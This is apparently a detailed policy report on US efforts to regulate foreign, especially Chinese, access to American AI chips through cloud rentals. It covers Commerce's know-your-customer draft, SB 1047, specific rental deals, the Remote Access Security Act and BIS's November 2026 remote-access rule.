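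Most large language models could do at least one of these things, so a provider would need a more precise test, which the draft does not contain. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later, in "interpretive rules" that it could update as the technology changed. It said only that these conditions might include the amount of computing used in training.

Biden's order set a temporary test for which models providers would have to report, to apply until Commerce chose its own. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in one data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second requires about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many doing 8-bit. A developer could therefore use 20,000 H100s for 146 days, reach 10²⁶ operations,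 and still not meet the cluster condition. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, apparently before Commerce had published a permanent definition.

The draft gives the provider 15 days to file a report after the transaction occurs or after the provider learns of it. The report gives the customer's identity, owners, payment details and internet addresses, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also explains how the model weights will be protected and lists any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to model weights or source code. Commerce would have learned something from these reports about the security of foreign models on American servers, although the draft sets no minimum standard for protecting them.

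"Knowledge" of reportable training includes being aware that it is highly probable, and a provider can't escape the duty to report by deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it credits for the investor's cloud. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the credits will pay for training a covered model. In another example, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on computers in someone else's building. The duty to report falls on the company doing the training, not the building's owner.

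### One customer who rents through a reseller

Suppose a Brazilian company rents 2,000 H100s for five months from a reseller in Chile that has an account with an American provider.

The Chilean reseller does the identity check. It asks the Brazilian company for its details and those of a founder who owns 40 percent of it, looks the company up in a business registry, and checks the founder's passport. If everything matches, it opens the account and begins logging the IP addresses the company connects from.

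The American provider makes the same kind of check on the reseller, which is its own customer. It also has to make sure the reseller has a compliant identification program. It doesn't routinely learn the Brazilian company's name.

| Information | Chilean reseller | American provider | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brazilian company's identity, owners and payment details | Collects and checks them | Receives them only if there is an AI training report | The same |
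| The reseller's name | – | Checks it | Receives it every year |
| The reseller's written procedures | Writes them | Keeps a copy | Can demand them within ten days |
| Number of customers, and details of unverified foreign accounts | Counts and describes them | Passes them on | Receives them every year |
| Details of a covered training run | Reports within 15 days | Passes them on | Receives them within 30 days |

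In five months, 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the temporary threshold in Biden's order, so under that test no one would have to report the company to Commerce. If Commerce had set a lower threshold that covered the run, and the company signed its contract on March 1, the reseller would have to tell the provider by March 16, and the provider would have to tell Commerce by March 31.

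If American investigators later suspected the Brazilian company of hacking, a record of its identity should exist, but it would be in Chile. The draft lets Commerce demand the reseller's procedures but not its customer files, so the investigators might still need help from the reseller or the Chilean authorities. The provider has some leverage over the reseller, because it must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has failed to fix problems with its identity checks.

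The end user could be harder to trace if the Brazilian company rented some of its chips to a third company. The regulation would probably make the Brazilian company a foreign reseller too, since it would be using an IaaS account to supply someone else. But BIS's commentary describes a foreign reseller as having an account with an American provider, and the Brazilian company's account is with the Chilean reseller. Commerce would have needed to clarify this in a final rule, because a customer trying to hide could easily add another reseller.

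### Objections to the scope and the standards

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the draft. One of its main complaints was that the draft didn't make clear which services it covered. The draft defines IaaS as a service on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", but BIS never explained that phrase. A broad reading could include a blogging site or online photo storage. Some services that BIS listed, such as content delivery networks, don't obviously let customers run their own software.

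According to the coalition, Commerce's low estimate was 25 affected companies, while the census category that best fits the definition has more than 17,000. Many of those companies probably don't rent out servers, but the size of the difference supports the coalition's complaint. A definition limited to servers with AI chips would have been much clearer, but it would have abandoned the original aim of catching hackers, who can use ordinary servers.

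The coalition also argued that the flexible standard gave providers too little guidance. A provider must learn something about every customer to know which ones are foreign, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence is enough to accept that someone is American. A cautious company facing large fines might demand documents from everyone. This concern seems right, especially for small firms that can't afford a fine for a wrong guess. The coalition suggested adding safe harbors, which are specific steps that would protect a provider from penalties.

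The coalition's objection about resellers is less convincing. It feared that resellers would have to hand their closely guarded customer lists to suppliers that might compete with them. But the draft defines a customer as whoever has the contract, so the reseller does the checking and normally keeps the names. It would have to pass them to its supplier only in a report on AI training. The coalition's objection about companies that build rented servers into their own products is stronger, because the draft doesn't clearly distinguish these companies from resellers.

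On AI training, the coalition argued that providers can't see what customers are running and so can't know when to report. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic about what providers can detect, at least for large training runs. Both could be right, since a provider would notice tens of thousands of busy GPUs but could not tell whether a smaller model might help a hacker. A fixed computing threshold would have resolved much of the coalition's objection. The coalition wanted Commerce to seek public comment on the technical test, and proposed letting providers rely on customers' statements about what they were training.

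### Would it stop anyone?

The coalition's best evidence was a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives who advise the president. The committee concluded that the identity checks in the 2021 order "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure, and might cause friction with allies. It recommended developing best practices against abuse before considering identity checks. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective.

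The committee's finding is a serious criticism of checks on small accounts, because a hacker needs a server for only a few days and can use a stolen identity or break into someone else's account. It is less persuasive for large AI rentals. A customer who wants thousands of GPUs for months has to pay millions of dollars and probably negotiate a contract, so a fake passport would not help much. Because the finding was about hackers, it is weak evidence on whether Commerce could identify a foreign AI developer.

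The coalition reports that Commerce expected each check to take 20 minutes and cost $39, whereas banks surveyed in 2022 spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The banks' reviews were probably much more thorough than most cloud customers would need. But even $4,500 would be trivial for a rental worth millions, while $39 could be more than a small customer's monthly bill.

### Privacy and the case for the checks

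The coalition warned against requiring everyone "to get a license to use the Internet". It was particularly worried about virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide users' traffic from outsiders. BIS may have meant to include them under "proxy services". Someone who uses an American VPN to avoid surveillance in their own country would have to give the provider their name and address and let it record every login. The coalition expected some customers to switch to foreign companies or give up services that protect them. Commenters in 2021 had also asked Commerce to respect European and Californian privacy law, and BIS replied that it had tried to make the draft consistent with American and international obligations.

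Supporters of the checks can fairly reply that a customer's identity does not reveal what the customer stores or computes. The identity rules would not have required providers to read users' files. But login records can show where people are and when they work, and the rules on AI training would have encouraged providers to look more closely at what customers do. A provider could limit this scrutiny by relying on chip counts and hours of use.

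Many commenters in 2021 wanted providers to keep customer records and the rule to cover a broad range of services. Some opposed any exemptions. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, was among those arguing for a very wide definition. According to the coalition, the association wanted to include domain registration, online advertising and payment companies, presumably because these also do business with pirate websites. The association's support may have made the draft look even more threatening to the coalition's members.

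The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that other industries already check their customers. Banking is the obvious example, and American banks' experience supports part of the argument for such checks, because a record of who opened an account can help investigators even if it doesn't deter the crime. One stated purpose of the proposed rule was to make it easier for law enforcement to get such records. The proposal's weakness was that the records most useful for finding people who hide behind resellers would often be abroad.

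### The rule's status in December 2026

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the draft. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a text collected in March 2025.

Agencies normally send significant rules to the White House for review before issuing them. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* list 187 items awaiting review in early December 2026. Among those that arrived between July 29 and December 4, the only one from BIS concerns equipment for separating lithium isotopes. A final version of the cloud proposal was therefore unlikely to be close, but this doesn't show whether Commerce has abandoned it, because an agency can leave a draft untouched for years without announcing that it has dropped it.

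In March 2026, the White House extended the national emergency over foreign hacking for another year. Of the two executive orders behind the draft, its notice lists the 2021 order as still in force and records that Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity checks. The reports on AI training would be harder to finalize, because the 2021 order doesn't mention AI.

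### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that would have required customer checks for large amounts of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The bill's checks applied to both American and foreign customers who used enough computing to train a "covered model". At first, this meant a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, or a sufficiently large modification of one. Performing 10²⁶ operations takes 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent of full speed, so training would pass $100 million if each hour cost more than about $1.43.

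| | Commerce's draft | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign customers, and American ones with foreign beneficial owners | Any customer, American or foreign |
| What triggers an identity check | Opening any IaaS account, even a free trial | Using enough computing to train a covered model |
| Providers covered | All American IaaS providers, plus foreign resellers through them | Operators of clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second |
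| Questions about purpose | None for ordinary accounts | Business purpose, and whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| How long to keep records | At least two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
| What the government sees | Annual certifications and reports of AI training | Records, if the state attorney general asks for them |

SB 1047 also required the cluster's operator to be able to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. Under Commerce's draft, a provider could close an account because it couldn't verify the customer, but it did not need a way to stop a verified customer's training run in an emergency.

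The bill avoided most of the privacy and cost problems with Commerce's proposal by restricting the checks to very large customers, so a person starting a blog would not have had to identify themselves. It also let operators ask companies for corporate contact details instead of information about a particular employee. Its weakness was that it required the customer's identity but did not specifically require the names of the people who owned or controlled the customer, so a shell company could have hidden its owners more easily than under Commerce's proposal.

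The 10²⁰ limit would also have excluded many smaller clouds. A provider whose largest cluster had 20,000 H100s would not have had to check a customer who rented the whole cluster long enough to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. The customer checks were a small part of the bill and failed with it. SB 53, which California passed a year later, put duties on large AI developers but did not bring back the checks on people who rent computing power.

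## Chinese companies renting restricted chips, and the Remote Access Security Act

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that were barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could still legally rent them. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required American providers to identify these customers, but the department could not have blocked them just for being Chinese. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed only the House of Representatives, would give the department that power.

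### Four rentals

| Customer | What it rented | Owner of the chips | Intermediary | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Nvidia A100s and H100s, for about $28,000 | Amazon | Yunda Technology | Not public |
| ByteDance | Nvidia chips, number not public | Oracle | None known | United States and Malaysia |
| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | None known | Indonesia |
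| Tencent | 15,000 B200 chips, for $1.2 billion | Datasection | An unnamed company | Japan |

All four rentals appear to have been lawful. American export rules mostly control where a chip goes and who receives it. Since 2023, they have also restricted sales of advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But none of the four customers received a chip. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) described such rentals in May 2026 as "perfectly legal", even in data centers in the United States.

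INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trains AI for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker. Aivres resold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat for about $100 million. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 over concerns about its support for China's military. Tom's Hardware explains that Aivres could still lawfully buy Nvidia's products and resell them within the export rules because it is an American company.

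Tan argues that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This probably understates what INF Tech could do. Its chips equal about 5,750 H100s, which at 40 percent of full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in 51 days. Training GPT-4 took about twice as many operations, by outside estimates. Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 78 days.

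In December 2025, the Financial Times identified Tencent's provider as Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to specialize in marketing software. Tencent got access through a third company, so Datasection's contract was not in Tencent's name.

Shenzhen University's rental was far smaller. In 2024, Reuters found a Chinese tender document recording a payment of about 200,000 yuan for an AWS account obtained through a Chinese intermediary. At AWS's list price that year, this was enough for about 12 days on one server with eight H100s. A check limited to large customers, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would not have caught this rental. Tan counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services.

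TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report by The Information that ByteDance, which created TikTok, rented Nvidia chips in the United States directly from Oracle, an American provider. Because the chips never left the country, no export took place. Oracle and ByteDance also have a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in leased data centers in Southeast Asia, and rents out the computing power. It became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, and the US government began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). In June 2025, American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises in Singapore, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list.

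Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026). That total overstates Megaspeed's real business because it includes loans, refundable deposits, and amendments to contracts that are also listed.

The customer in the largest entries is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed appears to have bought much of its hardware to fill Apex's orders. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, and Apex signed an agreement for the same number of "computing modules".

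Speedmatrix also ordered 249 modules with GB300 chips, a Blackwell design, for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, the modules were probably racks of 72 chips. Each chip can perform 2.5 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) at 16-bit precision, so the order would provide 249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops. A $1.1 billion supplement among the Apex entries adds exactly that much capacity.

Apex seems to have financed many of the machines too. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440, although another Reuters article calls the second an order. Both come to about $3.45 million per module, close to what Speedmatrix was paying for a rack. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that customers often prepay data center companies this way. Speedmatrix also pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral, according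 to the Financial Times.

Megaspeed therefore formally owned the chips, while a Chinese company had apparently paid for many of them in advance and had a claim on the business if the deal failed. Alibaba's subsidiary could not have imported the chips itself without an American license. A simple identity check would have changed little, because Megaspeed already knew that its customer belonged to Alibaba. Nobody outside the companies could see who used the machines. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that the records do not name the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely.

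American officials also suspect that someone physically diverted chips to China, which would be illegal. The records show no hardware reaching China, and Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers had delivered. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" of diversion. The department can list a company on that basis without proving that it broke the law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed and others made false declarations when buying servers.

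### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Two 2026 estimates put the total at about 670,000 and about 1 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies own roughly 1 million, excluding smuggled chips.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post on the newsletter The Substrate, bases the lower figure on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King also calculates the most that Chinese companies could be renting. The calculation starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds, which leaves about 16 million. American frontier labs use about 5 million of these, and further adjustments for smaller buyers leave about 9 million for everyone else to rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near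 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, narrow for INF Tech and wide for the ByteDance cluster in Johor. A simulation then repeatedly picks a random size from each range, adds the sizes up, and multiplies the total by an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The median was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

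Both estimates rely on much of the same reporting, so they support each other less than they seem to. ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered rentals is also largely a guess. INF Tech and Tencent account for about 43,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 to 6 percent of either total. Most of the rest must come from larger customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose rentals are harder to measure.

A companion ChinaTalk article estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents to train and run its models, almost the same as the first article's total for owned, smuggled and rented chips. The authors did not share their numbers until they had finished, but ChinaTalk concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Serving all of China's AI users takes only about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, so most of the 2.8 million depends on other assumptions.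 The match also doesn't show how much of the total is rented.

How much the rentals matter depends on how much computing power China has at home. King calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's supply by about 60 percent. ChinaTalk counts around 1.8 million in China, including smuggled chips, which would make the increase 37 percent.

Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of delays on the connection to China. That argument is unconvincing, because the chips in a cluster exchange data mainly with each other, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect the results. A better reason for doubt is that the rented chips are spread over many sites.

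The US government may not know how widely Chinese companies rent restricted chips. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as high as the latest American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent such chips a few days later. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

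### What the bill would change

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's powers, so that BIS could regulate remote access to an item as well as its export. BIS has said in several published opinions that cloud services are not exports. It can attach conditions to a license when a company ships chips to a foreign data center, but it has few ways to control the rental of chips located in the United States.

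The bill would restrict rentals only after BIS wrote regulations. Providers would then have to check that their customers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. The House and Senate versions give BIS very different amounts of discretion. The table compares the House text, from the Congressional Record's *REMOTE ACCESS SECURITY ACT* (2026), with the Senate text, S. 3519, as IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes it.

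| | House (H.R. 2683) | Senate (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau |
| Which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, such as advanced chips |
| Which connections | Any network connection from another location | Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) |

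Under the House text, the commerce secretary must also determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A careless provider could therefore face a civil penalty, but the bill does not make it easier to convict anyone of a crime. The secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations and the economic effects, but would not need their approval.

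Representative Michael Baumgartner, who cosponsored the House bill, told the House that remote access meant access by people from the four countries, as well as Hong Kong and Macau. His description matches the Senate version, but the House text would also let BIS restrict a customer in France.

The narrower Senate list may not cover companies like Apex. IAPS, a think tank, says the list covers entities "located or headquartered in" a listed country, or subject to its jurisdiction. INF Tech and Tencent clearly qualify. Apex is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, so whether it qualifies could depend on how BIS and the courts interpret those words. Explicitly including subsidiaries would be safer, since a Chinese company can easily set one up abroad.

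### Which cloud services to include

The Senate's restriction to IaaS leaves a more obvious loophole. A Chinese developer would need permission to rent bare servers, but might not need it to train the same model on a managed service such as Amazon's SageMaker, which counts as Platform as a Service (PaaS). IAPS recommends adding PaaS and naming services that let customers develop, train, fine-tune or operate AI models. This seems right, because the chips do the same work whether the customer or the provider manages the operating system.

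The House definition appears broad enough to cover Software as a Service (SaaS). A customer who sends questions to Claude, for example, uses restricted chips over the internet without controlling them. BIS could therefore use the definition to decide which foreigners may use American AI models. The definition could also cover ordinary business software.

The Commerce Department has already tried to restrict models under its existing powers. In 2026, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to transfer them to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter was based on rules about military and intelligence users. It applied to sending the models out of the country "in any manner". IAPS found it unclear whether this included a model answering a foreign customer's questions while its weights stayed on American servers.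 Anthropic shut off access to the models, apparently because it thought the letter did cover this.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use and offered Mythos 5.2 to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Commerce had presumably lifted or narrowed the restriction for these newer models by then, though the terms are unclear.

IAPS sees the episode as a reason for Congress to consider including SaaS, with clear limits, so that the government doesn't have to stretch rules written for other purposes. Separate legislation would be better, because renting thousands of chips for months poses different risks from asking a chatbot a question. A rule written for chip rental could easily disrupt millions of chatbot users.

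### Where the bill stands

The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the current bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had S. 3519, the Senate version that two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced in December 2025.

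The Senate had passed neither version by August 2026, and neither appears to have become law since. Both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In November, Commerce used its existing powers to restrict some remote access from China (McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). The bill would still matter for chips inside the United States.

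The Cloud Security Act, a milder House bill that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Such reports could help with small, suspicious accounts, but they would probably not reveal a customer like Apex, because a provider has little reason to report a company that has prepaid billions of dollars.

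### Arguments for controlling rentals

Supporters mainly argue that it makes no sense to stop a company from buying a chip and then let it rent the same one. As Representative Bill Huizenga said in the House debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The usual reply, made by Egan and Heim, is that a provider can always cut off a customer's access.

That reply is weaker than it was in 2023. A Chinese developer can download a finished model's weights in less than an hour, and closing its account afterwards would not recover them. The provider also has to be willing to cut off the customer. Indosat and Megaspeed are not American companies, and each bought chips expecting business from a Chinese customer.

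A second argument concerns military use. Tan notes that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips in its work on automated targeting. In the House debate, Baumgartner cited spyware, automated cyberattacks, and AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction as examples. Rented chips are good enough for training models and analyzing intelligence, but not for autonomous weapons or quick battlefield decisions, which require computers close by.

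The military argument for controls is still stronger for chip sales than for rentals. A Chinese military laboratory would take a serious risk by putting secret data on machines that a foreign company controls, especially if an American company supplied them. The more realistic danger is that a commercial developer trains a general model on rented chips and the military later uses a copy. Preventing this would require controls on commercial developers as well as military customers.

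Control over chip rentals could also give the United States more bargaining power. The Trump administration has traded relief from export controls for continued access to Chinese rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronics. An American offer to sell slightly better chips is worth less to China if its companies can already rent the best ones. Tan suggests that merely having the authority to restrict rentals would help, because the government could threaten to use it.

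American AI developers also have a commercial interest in controls on chip rental, since rented chips help Chinese competitors catch up. Nvidia argues against such controls, saying that wide access keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Kimi K3 gives the developers' side some support because it shows how quickly a Chinese company can approach the best American models, but it is uncertain how much rented American hardware contributed to it.

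### Arguments against controlling rentals

China could retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. China restricted rare earth exports in response to both this extension and American tariffs. The two governments then suspended the extension and the rare earth restrictions for a year. The threat is serious because China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

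Some opponents add that the United States can cut off rentals only once, and that doing so now would leave it with less to threaten later and make China try even harder to do without American chips. This is a good argument against using the power immediately but not against passing the bill, because BIS would not have to issue any regulations until it thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

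Another objection is that American intelligence agencies would lose a source of information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. If Chinese developers train models on American servers, the agencies might learn what those models can do.

The documented rentals make that benefit look small. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers outside the United States because American agencies have more power inside it. Indosat and Datasection are not American cloud companies, so the agencies could not simply use the powers they have over American companies to get their records. The argument is stronger for ByteDance's rentals from Oracle, which is American. Licenses that required detailed reports might preserve some of this information while letting the government refuse dangerous customers.

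Controls could also lead customers to buy Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware warns that strict controls speed up chip development in China, divide supply chains, and encourage the gray markets they are meant to stop. Data centers in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese suppliers to avoid American paperwork, and their governments might then adopt Chinese technical standards.

For now, China doesn't have many chips to offer them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made about 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than its median estimate for rentals. Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. The Chinese government was also pressing its technology companies to use domestic chips before any controls on rentals existed, so it might keep doing so whatever the US government did. The danger will grow as Chinese production increases.

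The hardest objection is that providers would have to find out whether a Chinese company was behind each customer, and a customer could use a shell company, a false location, or several providers at once. The checks would cost money, and BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips. Foreign governments may also resent American rules for data centers in their countries, although Singapore's prime minister said in November 2026 that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around American controls.

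Tan proposes concentrating on companies already on the Entity List and their affiliates, and requiring an audit when a customer's use passes a computing threshold. This would keep the burden manageable and catch deals as large as Tencent's. It would miss purchases like Shenzhen University's, but 12 days on one server matters little. For the biggest rentals, the provider should also have to find out who uses the machines, because in Megaspeed's case the end user is still unknown even though the customer's name was known from the start.

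## The US rule of November 2026 on data centers serving Chinese companies

From 2009 until November 2026, American export rules covered shipping a computer abroad but generally did not cover renting one out through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and it repeated this position in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS treated shipping hardware out of the country, sending software code abroad, and letting people abroad download it as exports. Letting a foreign customer use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the provider did not also hand over code, a license key or controlled technical information.

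This position works well enough for office software but fits AI training badly, because a developer that rents a chip for two years gets nearly everything it would get from owning it. Under the opinions, it was apparently lawful for INF Tech and Tencent to rent chips that they could not have bought without a license.

BIS could still set conditions on chip exports from the United States. Between 2024 and early 2026, it used this power three times to influence what happened later inside foreign data centers.

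### Earlier conditions on data centers

The validated end-user program lets BIS approve a trusted foreign buyer in advance, and BIS opened it to data centers in October 2024. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains, a data center that met the program's standards for physical security and cybersecurity could receive chips under one general authorization, so its suppliers no longer needed a license for each shipment. The data center also had to accept visits from American officials. The program was voluntary, which limited its effect on security. A data center that was willing to wait for individual licenses, or was in a country where it didn't need them, could ignore the standards.

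The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious. It divided the world into three tiers and gave most countries a quota of chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country. To get a large number of chips, a company in one of these countries needed validated end-user status or a partner that had it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that this status came with significant oversight and security requirements. These included FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for clouds holding its most sensitive unclassified data.

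The Diffusion Rule also covered chip rentals. For certain shipments, the buyer had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of allied countries, and Hogan Lovells points out that providing access through infrastructure as a service (IaaS) counted as a transfer. If the shipments totaled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added export controls on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

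None of this took effect in practice. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026, BIS attached narrower conditions to its new case-by-case review of chip sales to China, which covers chips like the H200. The buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and the list of its remote users, which Mayer Brown (2026) counts among the exporter's duties, concern who can log in. A host could satisfy these conditions without better locks or guards. They also rely on a data center in China to check its own customers for BIS, and BIS has little chance of verifying the result.

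The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left some doubt about the older controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that a license requirement from November 2023 still applied to these subsidiaries wherever they were (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In the same guidance, BIS (2026) told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a license to receive advanced chips, but could still rent them from a data center in Malaysia.

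### What the November rule requires

BIS closed most of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect immediately and BIS invited comments afterwards. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip of the kind BIS already controlled.

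Under the rule's central requirement, anyone who ships advanced chips to a foreign data center, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to a Chinese company. "Chinese company" here means any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. In January 2025, that group had 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is the only one with large AI developers.

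The rule covers both direct and indirect access to chips. Tencent got its chips in Japan through an intermediary, and the rule covers this arrangement if the supplier or the data center knows about it. The rule also covers Apex, the Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that rented from Megaspeed, because Apex's ultimate parent is in China. The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act is less clear about whether it covers companies like Apex.

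According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by dividing its machines among several buildings. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

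The license requirement continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian data center operator bought 5,000 chips to serve local banks and a year later offered 2,000 of them to ByteDance, it would need a license for the change, even though the chips would stay in the same racks. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. It also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but the new control has no such exemption.

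Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license. Without one, they "face future export restrictions". The schedule is tight because the government's procedures allow up to 90 days to decide an export license application. A host that needed a month to investigate its customers could apply immediately afterward and still miss the deadline.

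BIS will review applications case by case, which produces some odd results:

| How a Chinese company gets the chips | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them from the United States for a data center in China | Case by case, if it meets the January conditions | Presumption of refusal |
| Buys them for its own data center in another country | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |
| Rents more than 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data center | Case by case | Case by case |

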